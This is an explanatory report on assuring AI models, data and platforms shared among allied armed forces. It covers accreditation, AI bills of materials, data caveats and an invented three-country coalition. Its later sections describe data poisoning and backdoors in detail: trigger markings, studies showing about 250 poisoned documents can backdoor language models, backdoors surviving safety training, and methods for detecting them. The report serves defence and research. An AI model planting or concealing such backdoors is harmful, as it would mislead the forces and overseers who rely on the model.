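# Assurance of AI systems shared between allied armed forces

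## What allies share, and who vouches for it

Allied armed forces have shared intelligence, fuel and ammunition for generations. They now also share the data used to train artificial intelligence models, the finished models, the platforms that run them and the companies that make them. A model is a program that has learned a task from examples, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images, rather than following rules that somebody wrote. When several countries depend on one model, a mistake in it, or an enemy's tampering with it, can affect all of them. Each government is still responsible for what its own forces do, so someone in each country has to find out whether the shared system can be trusted, often without having built it and sometimes without permission to inspect it.

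### Assurance, testing, accreditation and certification

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system does what it should and resists attack in a stated use. The use has to be stated because evidence that a model finds tanks in desert pictures is weak evidence that it will find them in snow. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes the work as gathering evidence, often from several parties, and arranging it in a logical argument. Engineers call the result an assurance case. It is not a guarantee, and it has to include the results of trying to make the system fail. Dstl's rule of thumb is that a team that finds no evidence against the system has probably not looked hard enough.

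The evidence a system needs depends on its risk, meaning how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, and how many copies of the system run for how long. By that reasoning, a model needs stronger evidence when three armed forces adopt it than when one does, even if the model itself is unchanged.

Much of the evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Dstl distinguishes the four terms. A test checks one function and ends in a pass or a fail. An evaluation combines many tests with trial use to reach an overall judgement. Verification compares the system with its specification, and validation compares it with what the user needs. For example, if a contract requires a model to recognise forty types of vehicle in clear weather, a model that does so passes verification, but it can still fail validation if its users work in cloudy conditions.

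Security accreditation is a formal decision by a responsible authority that a system may handle information of a given classification on a given network. *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said in September 2026 that NATO had approved its services in every member state for material marked NATO Restricted, the alliance's lowest classification level. Spain's national cryptology centre did the evaluation. The approval covers rented computers, not the quality of the models later run on them. Even an authorisation for particular models may not cover their quality. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* reports that Amazon obtained US federal authorisations for two families of language models in its government cloud. Those authorisations concern the safe handling of data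 and do not show how often the models are wrong.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or process meets a written standard. Portugal's National Security Cabinet has certified AWS to handle information at the Portuguese equivalent of NATO Restricted, based on two published catalogues of security controls. AWS's announcement calls this decision both a "certification" and an "accreditation". The terms are often used interchangeably, so it is safer to ask who checked what, against which standard and for which use.

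The maker of a hypothetical model that finds military vehicles in satellite images could hold a certificate for a well-run development process even if nobody has counted how many vehicles the model misses. A security authority could accredit the model for a secret network because it leaks nothing and keeps intruders out, again without knowing how many vehicles it misses. Months of TEVV at a desert test range could produce plenty of numbers but give a northern army no assurance for winter. An army that has used the model on unclassified pictures for two years, checking the results by hand, may have good grounds for confidence in that use without any certificate or accreditation. Assurance without TEVV is unusual, but Dstl accepts that a supplier's track record gives limited assurance, which might be enough for sorting an old photograph archive but would not be enough for choosing targets.

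### Five things that allies share

How much a country can check depends on what its ally hands over, and a finished report lets it check very little. For example, one ally might tell another that twelve armoured vehicles stood at a crossroads at dawn. The recipient can read the text, the stated confidence and any caveat (a restriction on who may see the information or what they may use it for), and can compare the claim with its own sources. It usually cannot see the image behind the claim. It may not know whether an analyst or a model counted the vehicles, or what confidence threshold the model used. The UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), therefore covers AI outputs as well as the AI itself when it deals with sharing among partners.

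Shared data gives the recipient more to inspect. Allies exchange images, recordings and the labels people have given them. AUKUS partners, for example, have run jointly developed algorithms on recordings from all three countries' submarine-listening buoys, according to the Australian Department of Defence. A recipient can open every file and have its own analysts relabel a sample, but it is harder to tell what the sender left out or what happened to the files on the way. Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Dstl warns that an adversary needs to change only a small amount of data to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. A sample of a few hundred images could easily miss the altered data. In *Line of Effort 5*, the Canadian Department of National Defence says it wants to build common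 datasets with allies, but it also calls reliance on AI partners a potential strategic vulnerability.

A country can also share the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The US Department of Defense reported that AUKUS partners have already swapped models in a trial and retrained them in flight. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on its own computers, try it on any pictures it chooses and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data for a particular use. This gives a tester more freedom than any other kind of sharing. But nobody can tell what a model has learned by reading its weights, and the country sharing them normally keeps the training data. The UK Ministry of Defence requires every model meant for real use to come with written information, including its assumptions, its known errors and the conditions it was designed for. The ministry also classifies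 a model at least as highly as the data used to build it. A government that is not allowed to release its secret images may therefore be unable to release the weights of a model built with them.

On a common platform, users from many countries log in to one system. One example is NATO's N-MSS, a version of the US company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines military data and runs AI models on it. A country that uses such a platform but doesn't operate it can examine its own data and the results on its screens. The operator holds the servers, the activity logs and the record of which model version produced each result, so the country can inspect these only as far as the operator permits.

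Two countries can share a supplier without knowing it, and without any agreement between them, when their separate contractors build products on the same base model, a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for particular customers. Each country's contract determines what it can inspect, and neither country normally sees the other's contract. Under the British rules, contracting teams should consider access to data and algorithms as well as to the finished model, and check whether foreign export controls would stop the ministry from modifying or even operating what it has bought.

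Many European members of NATO share a supplier, the American AI industry. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian research institute, argues that European allies need to be able to use AI in defence without the United States, above all advanced models. One reason is access. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, that Washington decides which allies may use the American models most capable in cyber operations. The institute adds a reason that bears more directly on assurance. Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would keep complying with principles that both sides accepted, but American policy has since moved towards speed and away from regulatory constraint. An ally that still has the product may therefore no longer have grounds for believing that the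 maker tests it to a standard the ally would accept.

### Who decides

NATO consists of common headquarters, commands and agencies, and 32 member governments that make their own decisions. In its January digital strategy, NATO (2026) directs the common bodies to follow its principles but only advises members to do so. Members must follow the principles when they join a federated network, which links national networks under common rules, for political-military consultation or a NATO-led operation. Members also have discretion over standards, which they sign up to through Standardization Agreements (STANAGs). NATO's *Standardization* explains that a country may agree to implement a standard in whole or in part, with or without reservation.

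The alliance's AI policy divides power in the same way. NATO's first AI strategy, published in 2021, set out six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under reliability, the allies commit to testing and assurance within well-defined uses, through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", which leaves open whether NATO, the nations or both certify a system. When NATO revised the strategy in 2024, it made an alliance-wide testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) landscape one of its aims, and acknowledged that it still had to learn more about the existing testers, safety bodies and certification functions.

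National ministries do most of the vouching. In Britain, each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. If British forces are to use a foreign model, that officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. If a British model is going abroad, the officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The ministry uses "must" for obligations and "should" for good practice. This difference makes sense, because a government can more easily refuse to use a model than supervise another country's use of one. But it puts most of the burden on the receiving country, which usually knows less about the model.

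The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose partnership grew out of sharing intercepted communications. AUKUS joins Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to develop submarines and other military technology. Both groups are small, and their members trust each other with material they would not show to all of NATO. Neither has common headquarters and commands like NATO's, so approval remains with the individual governments. Canada, which belongs to the Five Eyes and NATO but not to AUKUS, has to work through more than one group at a time.

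Coalitions formed for a single operation are looser still. Countries join and leave, some have no standing alliance with the others, and a commander must get their systems working together within weeks.

### Federated Mission Networking

NATO developed its answer to that last problem in Afghanistan, where national contingents arrived with computer networks that did not connect. The Afghan Mission Network linked those networks. According to Federal News Network's *Afghanistan coalition network paves way for future contingency operations* (2011), it was designed to let coalition members exchange information without major changes to their national networks, and American and NATO officials considered it a success. The network was already in use when NATO's Military Committee, made up of the members' senior military representatives, approved a common domain. *Blockchain-Enabled Management Framework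 for Federated Coalition Networks* (2025) dates that approval to 2012.

The alliance then tried to have the arrangements ready before the next operation. The North Atlantic Council, its highest political body, approved Federated Mission Networking (FMN) on 30 January 2015 (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023). FMN is a standing collection of procedures, specifications and templates that a commander can use to set up a network for one operation or exercise and close it down afterwards. The Military Committee gives direction. The participants, including countries outside NATO, maintain the specifications together, and the commander of each mission is responsible for that mission's network. Participants are equal and remain responsible for their own equipment. They also undertake to share their vulnerabilities willingly, which is a demanding commitment for a defence ministry.

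NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking* sets out a framework that countries can join at different levels. Some bring a complete network of their own, while a "hosted user" cannot provide the infrastructure and works on someone else's. The management group now has 43 nations or affiliates, AFCEA reports. Sweden has been connecting to a US Army network in Europe under the same framework, which aligns policies, security standards and infrastructure, according to DVIDS's *Sweden Joins USAREUR-AF Mission Partner Network*. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an American officer on NATO's Maven team described a decade of "incremental, really hard progress."

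FMN supports interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together and use each other's information. Whether a model can be trusted is a separate question. Suppose two countries agree on a message format with fields for vehicle type, position, time and confidence, and both send a detection with a confidence of 0.9. One country's model may be right nine times out of ten when it gives that figure, and the other's six times out of ten. The common format lets an officer at headquarters read both messages, but it also makes the weaker detection look as reliable as the stronger one.

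Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, raised this difficulty in May 2026 (Defense News, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, 2026). He distinguished the old question of who may share what from harder ones: whose model, trained on what data, with what documented assumptions and confidence threshold, and in what context. NATO's hundreds of standardisation agreements include data formats, and Lynch thinks the alliance is good at such governance. He proposes one common AI model and interface for national and commercial partners across NATO. That would make the figures easier to compare, but it would also give every member the same blind spots, making common-cause failure more likely, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, dataset or supplier.

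### An invented coalition

In an invented example, three countries, A, B and C, take part in one operation. A trains a model that recognises vehicles in satellite images and gives the weights to B. B fine-tunes the model for the region where the forces will operate. C cannot build models, so it contributes images to B's fine-tuning and uses B's version. All three send reports to a joint headquarters, which combines them into one picture for the commander.

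| In the invented coalition | Receives | Can inspect | Cannot normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No model or data from its partners | Its own training data and original model | What B's fine-tuning changed |
| B | A's weights, C's images | The behaviour of A's model; each of C's images | A's training data; how C collected and handled its images |
| C | B's version of the model | The results on its own images, if it has people to test them | A's training data; most of B's work |
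| Joint headquarters | Reports from A, B and C | The text and stated confidence of each report | The models and images behind the reports |

C takes part fully but relies on others for its models, much as FMN's hosted user relies on others for its network. If A, B and C all report a column of tanks on the same road, an officer at headquarters may treat the reports as three separate confirmations. But all three trace back to the model that A trained, so if that model mistakes a type of lorry for a tank, B and C may well make the same mistake.

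Before a commander relies on the combined picture, the partners have to record what they share and on what terms. They can use that record to trace how tampered images or weights would reach a partner, and how a false report or a planted instruction would spread once the system is running. Testers use those routes to decide where to test. Their results go to the authorities that approve the system, and each government decides how far it will accept the others' evidence in place of its own. The partners also need a plan in case a supplier or a government withdraws, and people to update and monitor the system in service and, if necessary, switch it off.

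## Recording what is shared and setting terms for data

The first task in assuring a shared system is to make an inventory of every dataset, model, version and supplier, and of everyone who has received each item, including those who got it second-hand. A country might discover mistakes in a set of images that it gave to its allies a year ago, and the allies would need to know quickly whether they had trained any of their models on those images. Without this record, the allies could not find out. The partners also have to agree on who may see each item, what they may do with it, and what happens if its owner wants it back.

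### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies already keep inventories of this kind. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, so that users who learn of a flaw in a component can check whether their software contains it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said in 2023 that SBOMs should also list AI models and the data they depend on.

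In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a forum for the seven governments' cybersecurity agencies, set out what an AI bill of materials should contain. The entries for each model include its version, its producers, how they trained it, its known weaknesses and its lineage (the earlier models it came from and any known models made from it). The entries for each dataset include where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and whether it contains sensitive material such as national security data. Together these entries record a system's provenance, meaning where its data and models came from and what was done to them.

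The guidelines distinguish the author of a list from the maker of the component, so a country can write its own list for a foreign model. The country should enter "unknown" if the maker gives no version number or if the country has no access to the model file. For an ally that has received a finished model, the number of unknowns is a fair measure of how much it is accepting without verification.

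One entry, the hash, lets the recipient check that the model file it received is the one that was sent. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights gives a different hash. The sending country can publish the model's hash, and the recipient can repeat the calculation on the file that arrives and compare the results. A digital signature proves who published the hash.

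*AI Data Security*, joint guidance issued by American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies in May 2025, recommends the same tools for data. It advises organisations to track provenance, use hashes to check data in storage and in transit, and sign approved revisions so that later users can tell them from unauthorised changes. A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since its owner calculated the hash, so it cannot reveal whether somebody poisoned the data before then.

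The G7 guidelines are voluntary. In July, a wider group of 18 agencies issued CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). That list covers software in general, including AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. Neither list has the backing of all the Five Eyes countries, because Australia and New Zealand are not in the G7 and Britain's agency is not among the 18.

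More detail is not always obtainable. Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* reported that the US Army had intended to demand an exhaustive AI bill of materials from its contractors, but settled for a "baseball card" of key facts and planned to improve its own ability to detect bad code and poisoned data instead. An army with its own laboratories can manage with a short list from the supplier, but a smaller ally without them loses more, because the list may be most of the evidence it has.

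Bills of materials also mainly record what went into a product. The G7 guidelines have no entry for the organisations that later received it. Allies need one, because a country that finds a fault has to warn everyone who holds a copy. A short inventory for the invented coalition of A, B and C might look like this, with the last column added to record recipients.

| Item (all invented) | Made by | Built from | Terms | Passed on to |
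|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's images, version 3 | A | A's satellites; labels from a contractor | Must stay in A | Nobody |
| Model A-1 | A | A's images, version 3 | B may fine-tune it and share the result within the coalition | B |
| C's images, version 1 | C | Pictures bought from a satellite company | B only; vehicle recognition in this operation only | B |
| Model B-1 | B | Model A-1; C's images; B's own images | Not yet agreed | C |
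| Vehicle reports | A, B and C | Models A-1 and B-1 | Coalition members only | Joint headquarters |

If A's contractor admits to labelling some lorries as tanks, the inventory shows that model A-1 was trained on those labels, that B-1 was derived from A-1, and that C is using B-1. A's own delivery records would show only that it had sent a model to B.

The inventory is sensitive because it would show an enemy which models the operation depends on and which company sells pictures to C. C might reasonably give its partners the name and hash of its dataset but withhold the details of its sources. B could still check that it has the right files, but it would know less about where they came from.

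### Caveats that software can enforce

The terms in the table are caveats, some on access and some on use. For example, an officer may be allowed to look at an image but not to choose a target from it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI work in the NATO team that runs N-MSS, told SIGNAL Media that a country can attach either kind of caveat to intelligence it gives NATO, and that the alliance observes it. Much of this still depends on people reading the markings and remembering not to forward restricted emails.

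Software can only apply caveats it can read, so the allies have to write them in the same way. NATO's standard for this, STANAG 4774, sets the format of a confidentiality label, so a computer in B can process a label written in C without anybody retyping it. The label names the security policy it follows, for example NATO's or a country's own, then gives the classification and any further categories, such as the countries that may receive the data.

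STANAG 4778 covers binding, which keeps a label attached to its data. The label can be inside the file, in a wrapper that holds both, or in a separate record that points to the file. The sender can also sign the label and the data together. If someone later replaces "secret" with "unclassified", the signature no longer matches and the receiving system can reject the file.

STANAG 5636 adds a common core of metadata (information about data, such as its title, creator and date). This core includes the confidentiality label, along with other metadata that helps a partner find a file and judge whether it is still worth using.

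These standards define how to write a restriction and attach it to data, but the system that holds the data still has to enforce it. Lubecke gave an example from N-MSS, in which a country provides a commercial image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. The team adds a "not for targeting" tag to the image's metadata. When an officer opens a targeting workflow, the software leaves out any image with that tag, so the officer "can't even make the mistake anymore," Lubecke said. The image could still appear elsewhere in the system, for instance to an analyst checking whether a bridge is standing.

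Lubecke contrasts this with a "walled garden", in which the database is the only protection and anyone who gets past the wall can see everything. In N-MSS, cryptography binds the protection to each piece of data as it moves from one NATO system to another. This account comes from an officer who helps run the system, and it describes what the software can do without reporting how often it has failed.

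The tag prevents only one kind of mistake, and only if the supplying country applies it correctly and every targeting workflow checks for it. It doesn't stop an analyst from finding a vehicle in the image, typing the coordinates into a report and sending the report to the targeting staff. The report is a new document, and somebody has to decide whether the image's caveat applies to it.

### When restricted data trains a model

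An AI system can use a document without being trained on it. NATO's digital assistant, AIDA, answers questions by retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of files for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them and cites its sources. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the collection holds hundreds of thousands of files with different classifications. In a system of this type, each file stays separate and can keep its own label. The software can check a user's permissions before it searches, and if a country withdraws a file, the next search will not find it.

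In training, by contrast, each image slightly changes many of a model's weights, and the next image changes them again, so no part of the final weights file holds C's images and could carry C's label. Some information about the images may still survive, because models can memorise parts of their training data, which a skilled attacker can sometimes extract.

The British defence ministry's rule is that a model is classified at least as highly as its training data, so the same minimum applies to its weights. *AI Data Security* advises that a system's outputs should in general have the same classification as its input data. Caveats about recipients and uses are harder to combine than classifications, which are levels that people can compare to take the highest.

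In the invented coalition, C released its images to B alone, for vehicle recognition in this operation. If model B-1 inherits the caveats on everything used to make it, a country may receive it only if every one of those caveats allows it. A would then be unable to receive B-1, even though B-1 began as A's own model, because C did not release its images to A. Each further contributor can only narrow the list of recipients and permitted uses, so a model with a dozen contributors might have hardly any lawful users. The rule also creates a problem for the joint headquarters, which receives reports that B-1 helped to produce but is not mentioned in C's caveat.

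If C's caveat on its images does not carry over to the trained weights, B could use the model in a different war, or pass it to a country that C would never have chosen to help. C would probably stop contributing images once it understood this.

As a compromise, C might let A have B-1 once testers have tried and failed to recover C's images from the weights, but still limit its use to the present operation. That would protect the images reasonably well, although a better attack might succeed. C would have to trust A to keep its promise about use, because A could run the copy on its own computers without C's knowledge.

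Taking data back is harder than restricting it. If C leaves the coalition, B can delete C's files, but the dependable way to remove their influence on B-1 is to fine-tune A-1 again without them. B can do that only if it still has A-1, its other images and a record of the training, which is another reason to keep the inventory. Researchers have developed quicker methods, called machine unlearning, but it is difficult to verify that none of the data's influence remains. B could instead plan for withdrawal from the start by training a separate model on each contribution and combining the models' answers, so that it could drop C's model later. The combined system may be less accurate than a single model trained on everything. None of these methods recovers copies of the weights that B has already given away.

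In federated learning, partners train a model jointly but keep their own data and exchange only model updates, so C would not have to hand over its images. The same question would remain about the finished weights, which would still contain what the model learned from C's images.

The written rules therefore settle only some of these questions. Under the NATO standards, B can label a file of weights as it would any other file, but the standards don't specify what to put on the label. The British rule sets a minimum classification. The G7 guidelines have entries for a dataset's sensitivity, for the licences of datasets and models, and for a model's lineage. B can use these to record where B-1 came from and which terms applied to each ingredient, but they don't determine which terms apply to B-1 itself. The coalition's own agreement has to settle whether caveats pass to the weights, who may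 receive the weights, and what B owes C after a withdrawal. C should insist on answers before it sends any images, while it can still refuse.

### Whether to share more

NATO wants its members to share much more data. Its data strategy of May 2025 treats data as a strategic asset and aims to turn NATO into a "data-centric organisation", according to *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025), from the British research institute Chatham House. The strategy is meant to work through the Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, a framework for exchanging data among the allies and their partners. Chatham House was still calling the framework "proposed" in June 2025.

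Other plans depend on the same exchange. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* reports that the allies committed at their Ankara summit to developing a warfighting cloud and AI models and making them interoperable. On 25 November 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the NATO command responsible for future capabilities, presented a combat cloud to all 32 members. It is due to operate in 2027, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026). Allies don't yet agree on where such data may be stored. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) notes that they have little common understanding of what makes a cloud "sovereign", and that this delays purchases.

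Vandier has also complained that outdated security policies limit the allies' ability to share classified information, and so hold back NATO's use of AI. The news outlet Rapporteur reported the complaint in November 2026, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated it in *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026). ПРАЙМ's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian-language report from the state-owned business agency Prime, quotes the key sentence as Rapporteur's own text, so that sentence is best read as a summary of the admiral's view. Russian state media have an interest in publicising NATO's difficulties, but people without that interest describe the same problem.

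Major General Paul Lynch, the NATO intelligence official who has asked for common documentation of models, said in May that commercial data mostly enters NATO through "exceptions and workarounds". According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), the alliance is only now working on classification guides and rules on who may receive such data. Zuber and Herr (2026), in *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, attribute the difficulty to how the alliance works. NATO has no central intelligence agency and relies on 32 national systems, each of which decides what to share, when and with whom. A NATO centre combines their intelligence, but national caveats and uneven trust limit what it can do. NATO now refers to a "responsibility to share" alongside the older "need to know", but it cannot make members contribute sensitive intelligence.

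Speed is the main argument for sharing more. Zuber and Herr cite Delta, the Ukrainian system that combines satellite images, radar and drone reports. It cut the time between detecting a target and engaging it from about 72 hours to roughly two minutes, and they credit the combination of sources more than any single sensor. Drones and aircraft crossed into allied airspace on NATO's eastern flank on at least thirteen days in the last months of 2025, and a warning held for a release decision there may arrive too late. AI strengthens the argument because a model can search more images than any staff of analysts, if it has access to them.

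But Ukraine has a single government and a single command. It also put speed ahead of security, which was reasonable for a country fighting for its existence but left parts of its cloud vulnerable. NATO would be exposing the secrets of 32 countries. An intelligence service that releases an image may reveal what its satellite can see, and one that releases an intercepted message may lose the source. Every additional user is another person who could leak. La Lettre and its partners report in *The incident that alerted NATO to China's alleged espionage* (2026) that an intern was found in April near the office of NATO's top commander. The authorities arrested the alleged spy in July, and Belgian security services suspect accomplices inside and outside the alliance. The allegation is unproven. Leaks can also come from the top of a government. Chatham House notes that a leak of intelligence from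 the US administration made Europeans worry about how the strongest ally handles military secrets.

Zuber and Herr propose a federated cloud in which each country keeps ownership and control of its data, while common infrastructure and a standard tagging system allow selective release. This would address much of the complaint about old rules, because an ally could release one image to three countries for one purpose instead of choosing between opening a whole database and sending nothing. It would suit data that stays in separate, labelled files. Caution matters much more when a partner wants the data for training, because a mistaken release is then very hard to undo. In the invented coalition, C could let its partners search its images under a caveat and still refuse to let B train on them. The resulting model would be worse at recognising vehicles in the places C knows best.

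## Tracing how tampered data or models reach partners

The partners can also use the coalition's inventory to work out how far tampering would spread. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) borrows two terms from research on food supply. Tracing means working back from a product to its ingredients, and tracking means working forward from an ingredient to everything made with it. If model B-1 behaves strangely, B traces it back to A's weights and C's images. If C learns that somebody broke into its image store, it tracks the images forward to B-1, which its own forces also use.

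### Poisoned images in a shared training set

Suppose an enemy agent at the satellite company that supplies C alters 250 of the 100,000 pictures in a delivery, so that a model trained on them will overlook vehicles with a certain marking. This is data poisoning, and the marking is the trigger of a backdoor. C has the best chance of noticing, because it can ask the company for the originals and compare the delivery with another company's pictures of the same places. A spot check is less promising. If C's analysts examine 300 pictures at random, they have a 47% chance of getting none of the altered ones, and an analyst who does get one still has to see that something is wrong.

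C's hash doesn't reveal the tampering, because C calculated it afterwards. B then prepares the images for training. In a traffic-monitoring project that Barclay and colleagues describe, the developers enlarged their training set by duplicating some pictures and cropping or flipping the copies. If B does the same, one altered picture becomes several, and the copies no longer match the hashes of the originals. B has to record which original each copy came from, or it may not find every altered copy later.

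B could also screen what it receives. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) describes a "data curator", software that checks each partner's data before adding it to a common training set. The research received funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry. The curator converts formats and labels, so that one country's "lorry" and another's "truck" get the same label. It compares new data with data it has already accepted as safe and applies rules about how far to trust each source. These rules can vary by label. For example, B might accept C's labels for lorries but have its own analysts check every tank label.

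Verma and colleagues also give a rule for when a partner's data is worth having. A training set of Q examples, a fraction ν of them wrong, has Q(1 − ν) correct examples, and a country gains from sharing if the combined set has more correct examples than its own. Suppose B has 200,000 images with 2% mislabelled, which leaves 196,000 correct. C's delivery, despite its 250 altered pictures, adds 99,750 correct images and raises the total to 295,750, so B should accept it under this rule. The rule suits accidental mistakes, which are scattered and partly cancel out, but the 250 altered pictures all train the model to make the same error.

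Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few poisoned documents in a large training set can affect a language model, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

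Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. A backdoor planted with 250 documents worked in models of every size tested, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest; 100 documents were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

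B is fine-tuning an existing model, which the same team also tested. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests. It did about as well on standard tests of ability as a model trained without poisoned examples.

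The figure of 250 should not be applied to satellite images. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and a model that recognises vehicles might need far fewer altered examples or far more. The finding about dilution is more likely to apply, at least as a warning that B can't assume a large stock of clean images will cancel the effect of a small number of bad ones.

After training, B's usual accuracy tests will probably look normal, because the test pictures don't contain the marking. C will see nothing odd in its copy either. A may be the partner best placed to help, because its model didn't learn from C's images, which A has never seen. If all three countries photograph the same road, A will report vehicles that B and C miss. An officer at the joint headquarters could notice the disagreement, provided that the software keeps the three reports separate and doesn't settle disagreements by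 majority vote, which would discard A's correct report.

B could make a similar comparison before anyone uses the model, by fine-tuning a second copy of A-1 without C's images and running both versions on the same pictures. The two should differ most on terrain that only C has photographed, so B should investigate any large difference elsewhere. This method requires a second round of training, and it fails if none of the pictures contains the marking.

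### A backdoor in A's weights

Suppose a dishonest contractor in A tampers with model A-1 before it leaves the country. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in the model file, which runs when somebody loads the model, from a backdoor that the model has learned. Malware scanners are a reasonable defence against malicious code, but they won't find a learned backdoor because it consists of weights, like the rest of the model.

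A is much more likely than its partners to discover the tampering because it has the training data, the labels and the records of who changed what. B receives the weights and confirms that they match A's hash. It then fine-tunes the model on pictures of its own region, but this may not remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to correct mistakes that the model makes on B's pictures. If none of those pictures contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no mistakes to correct and will probably remain.

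Experiments disagree to some extent on whether backdoors survive further training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known one, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) put backdoored language models through several kinds of safety training. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and then train against it, even made them harder to detect. Souly and colleagues, however, planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a finished assistant.

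The best evidence on image models comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to remove backdoors by further training, by cutting out parts of the model, and by training a new model to imitate the old one. Some methods made the trigger much less effective while keeping most of the model's accuracy. None could guarantee a clean model, and the programme concluded that complete removal remains unsolved. B should therefore expect that a backdoor in A-1 could reach B-1, and C along with it.

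All three countries might then miss the same vehicles, and because their reports would agree, the joint headquarters would lose the warning it had with C's poisoned images.

### Searching a model for backdoors

Because B holds the weights, it can search them for a backdoor before it uses them. TrojAI paid several teams to write backdoor detectors and tested them on hidden collections of clean and tampered models. The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is quick, but it works best when the model is small and the analyst has similar models for comparison. B would probably have to get those from A, the country whose work it is trying to check. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably makes the model go wrong. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues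 consider it arguably more successful.

One of the programme's scores is the probability that a detector rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In September 2022, 96 detectors from six teams averaged 0.924 on models that classify images. A month earlier, 70 detectors had averaged 0.910 on models that find objects within a larger picture, which is closer to spotting vehicles from above. These averages leave out detectors that fell below a minimum standard. In another object-detection round, in February 2023, only one team's detectors met the standard, averaging 0.898. Those of two other teams averaged 0.758 and 0.722.

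Those are encouraging results for a problem that had hardly any tools in 2019, but several of the details are bad news for B:

- Detectors did worse on models with few categories. In the September 2022 round they were right about 76% of the time when a model had fewer than 15 categories, and 87% when it had more. A model that sorts vehicles into a dozen types would be in the harder group.
- Triggers that change the whole picture, such as a colour filter, were easier to find than small local ones. A marking on a vehicle is small and local.
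- Detectors tended to fit the particular models that their makers had practised on. When the testers tried to run older detectors on a newer set of models, a software upgrade had left the detectors unable to load them.

Some alarms also came from clean models. Without any tampering, a model can learn a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass, and an enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". If B's detector raises an alarm about A-1, B may be unable to tell sabotage from careless training. B should want the fault fixed in either case, but it would be unwise to accuse A of harbouring a spy on this evidence alone.

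In the programme's tests, a combination of detectors from different teams performed better than combinations from a single team, although the advantage was less consistent on data that the testers had held back. If A, B and C each scan A-1 with their own tool and compare the results, they may therefore catch more than B would with three similar tools. C would need to find people to run its scan, and A would have to agree to share the weights with C.

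Detection has advanced further for language models, which allies use to search and summarise documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training text and picks out the strings that recur. It then adds each string to the start of ordinary questions and measures whether the model's internal activity and answers change as a trigger would change them. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because an approximate one often works.

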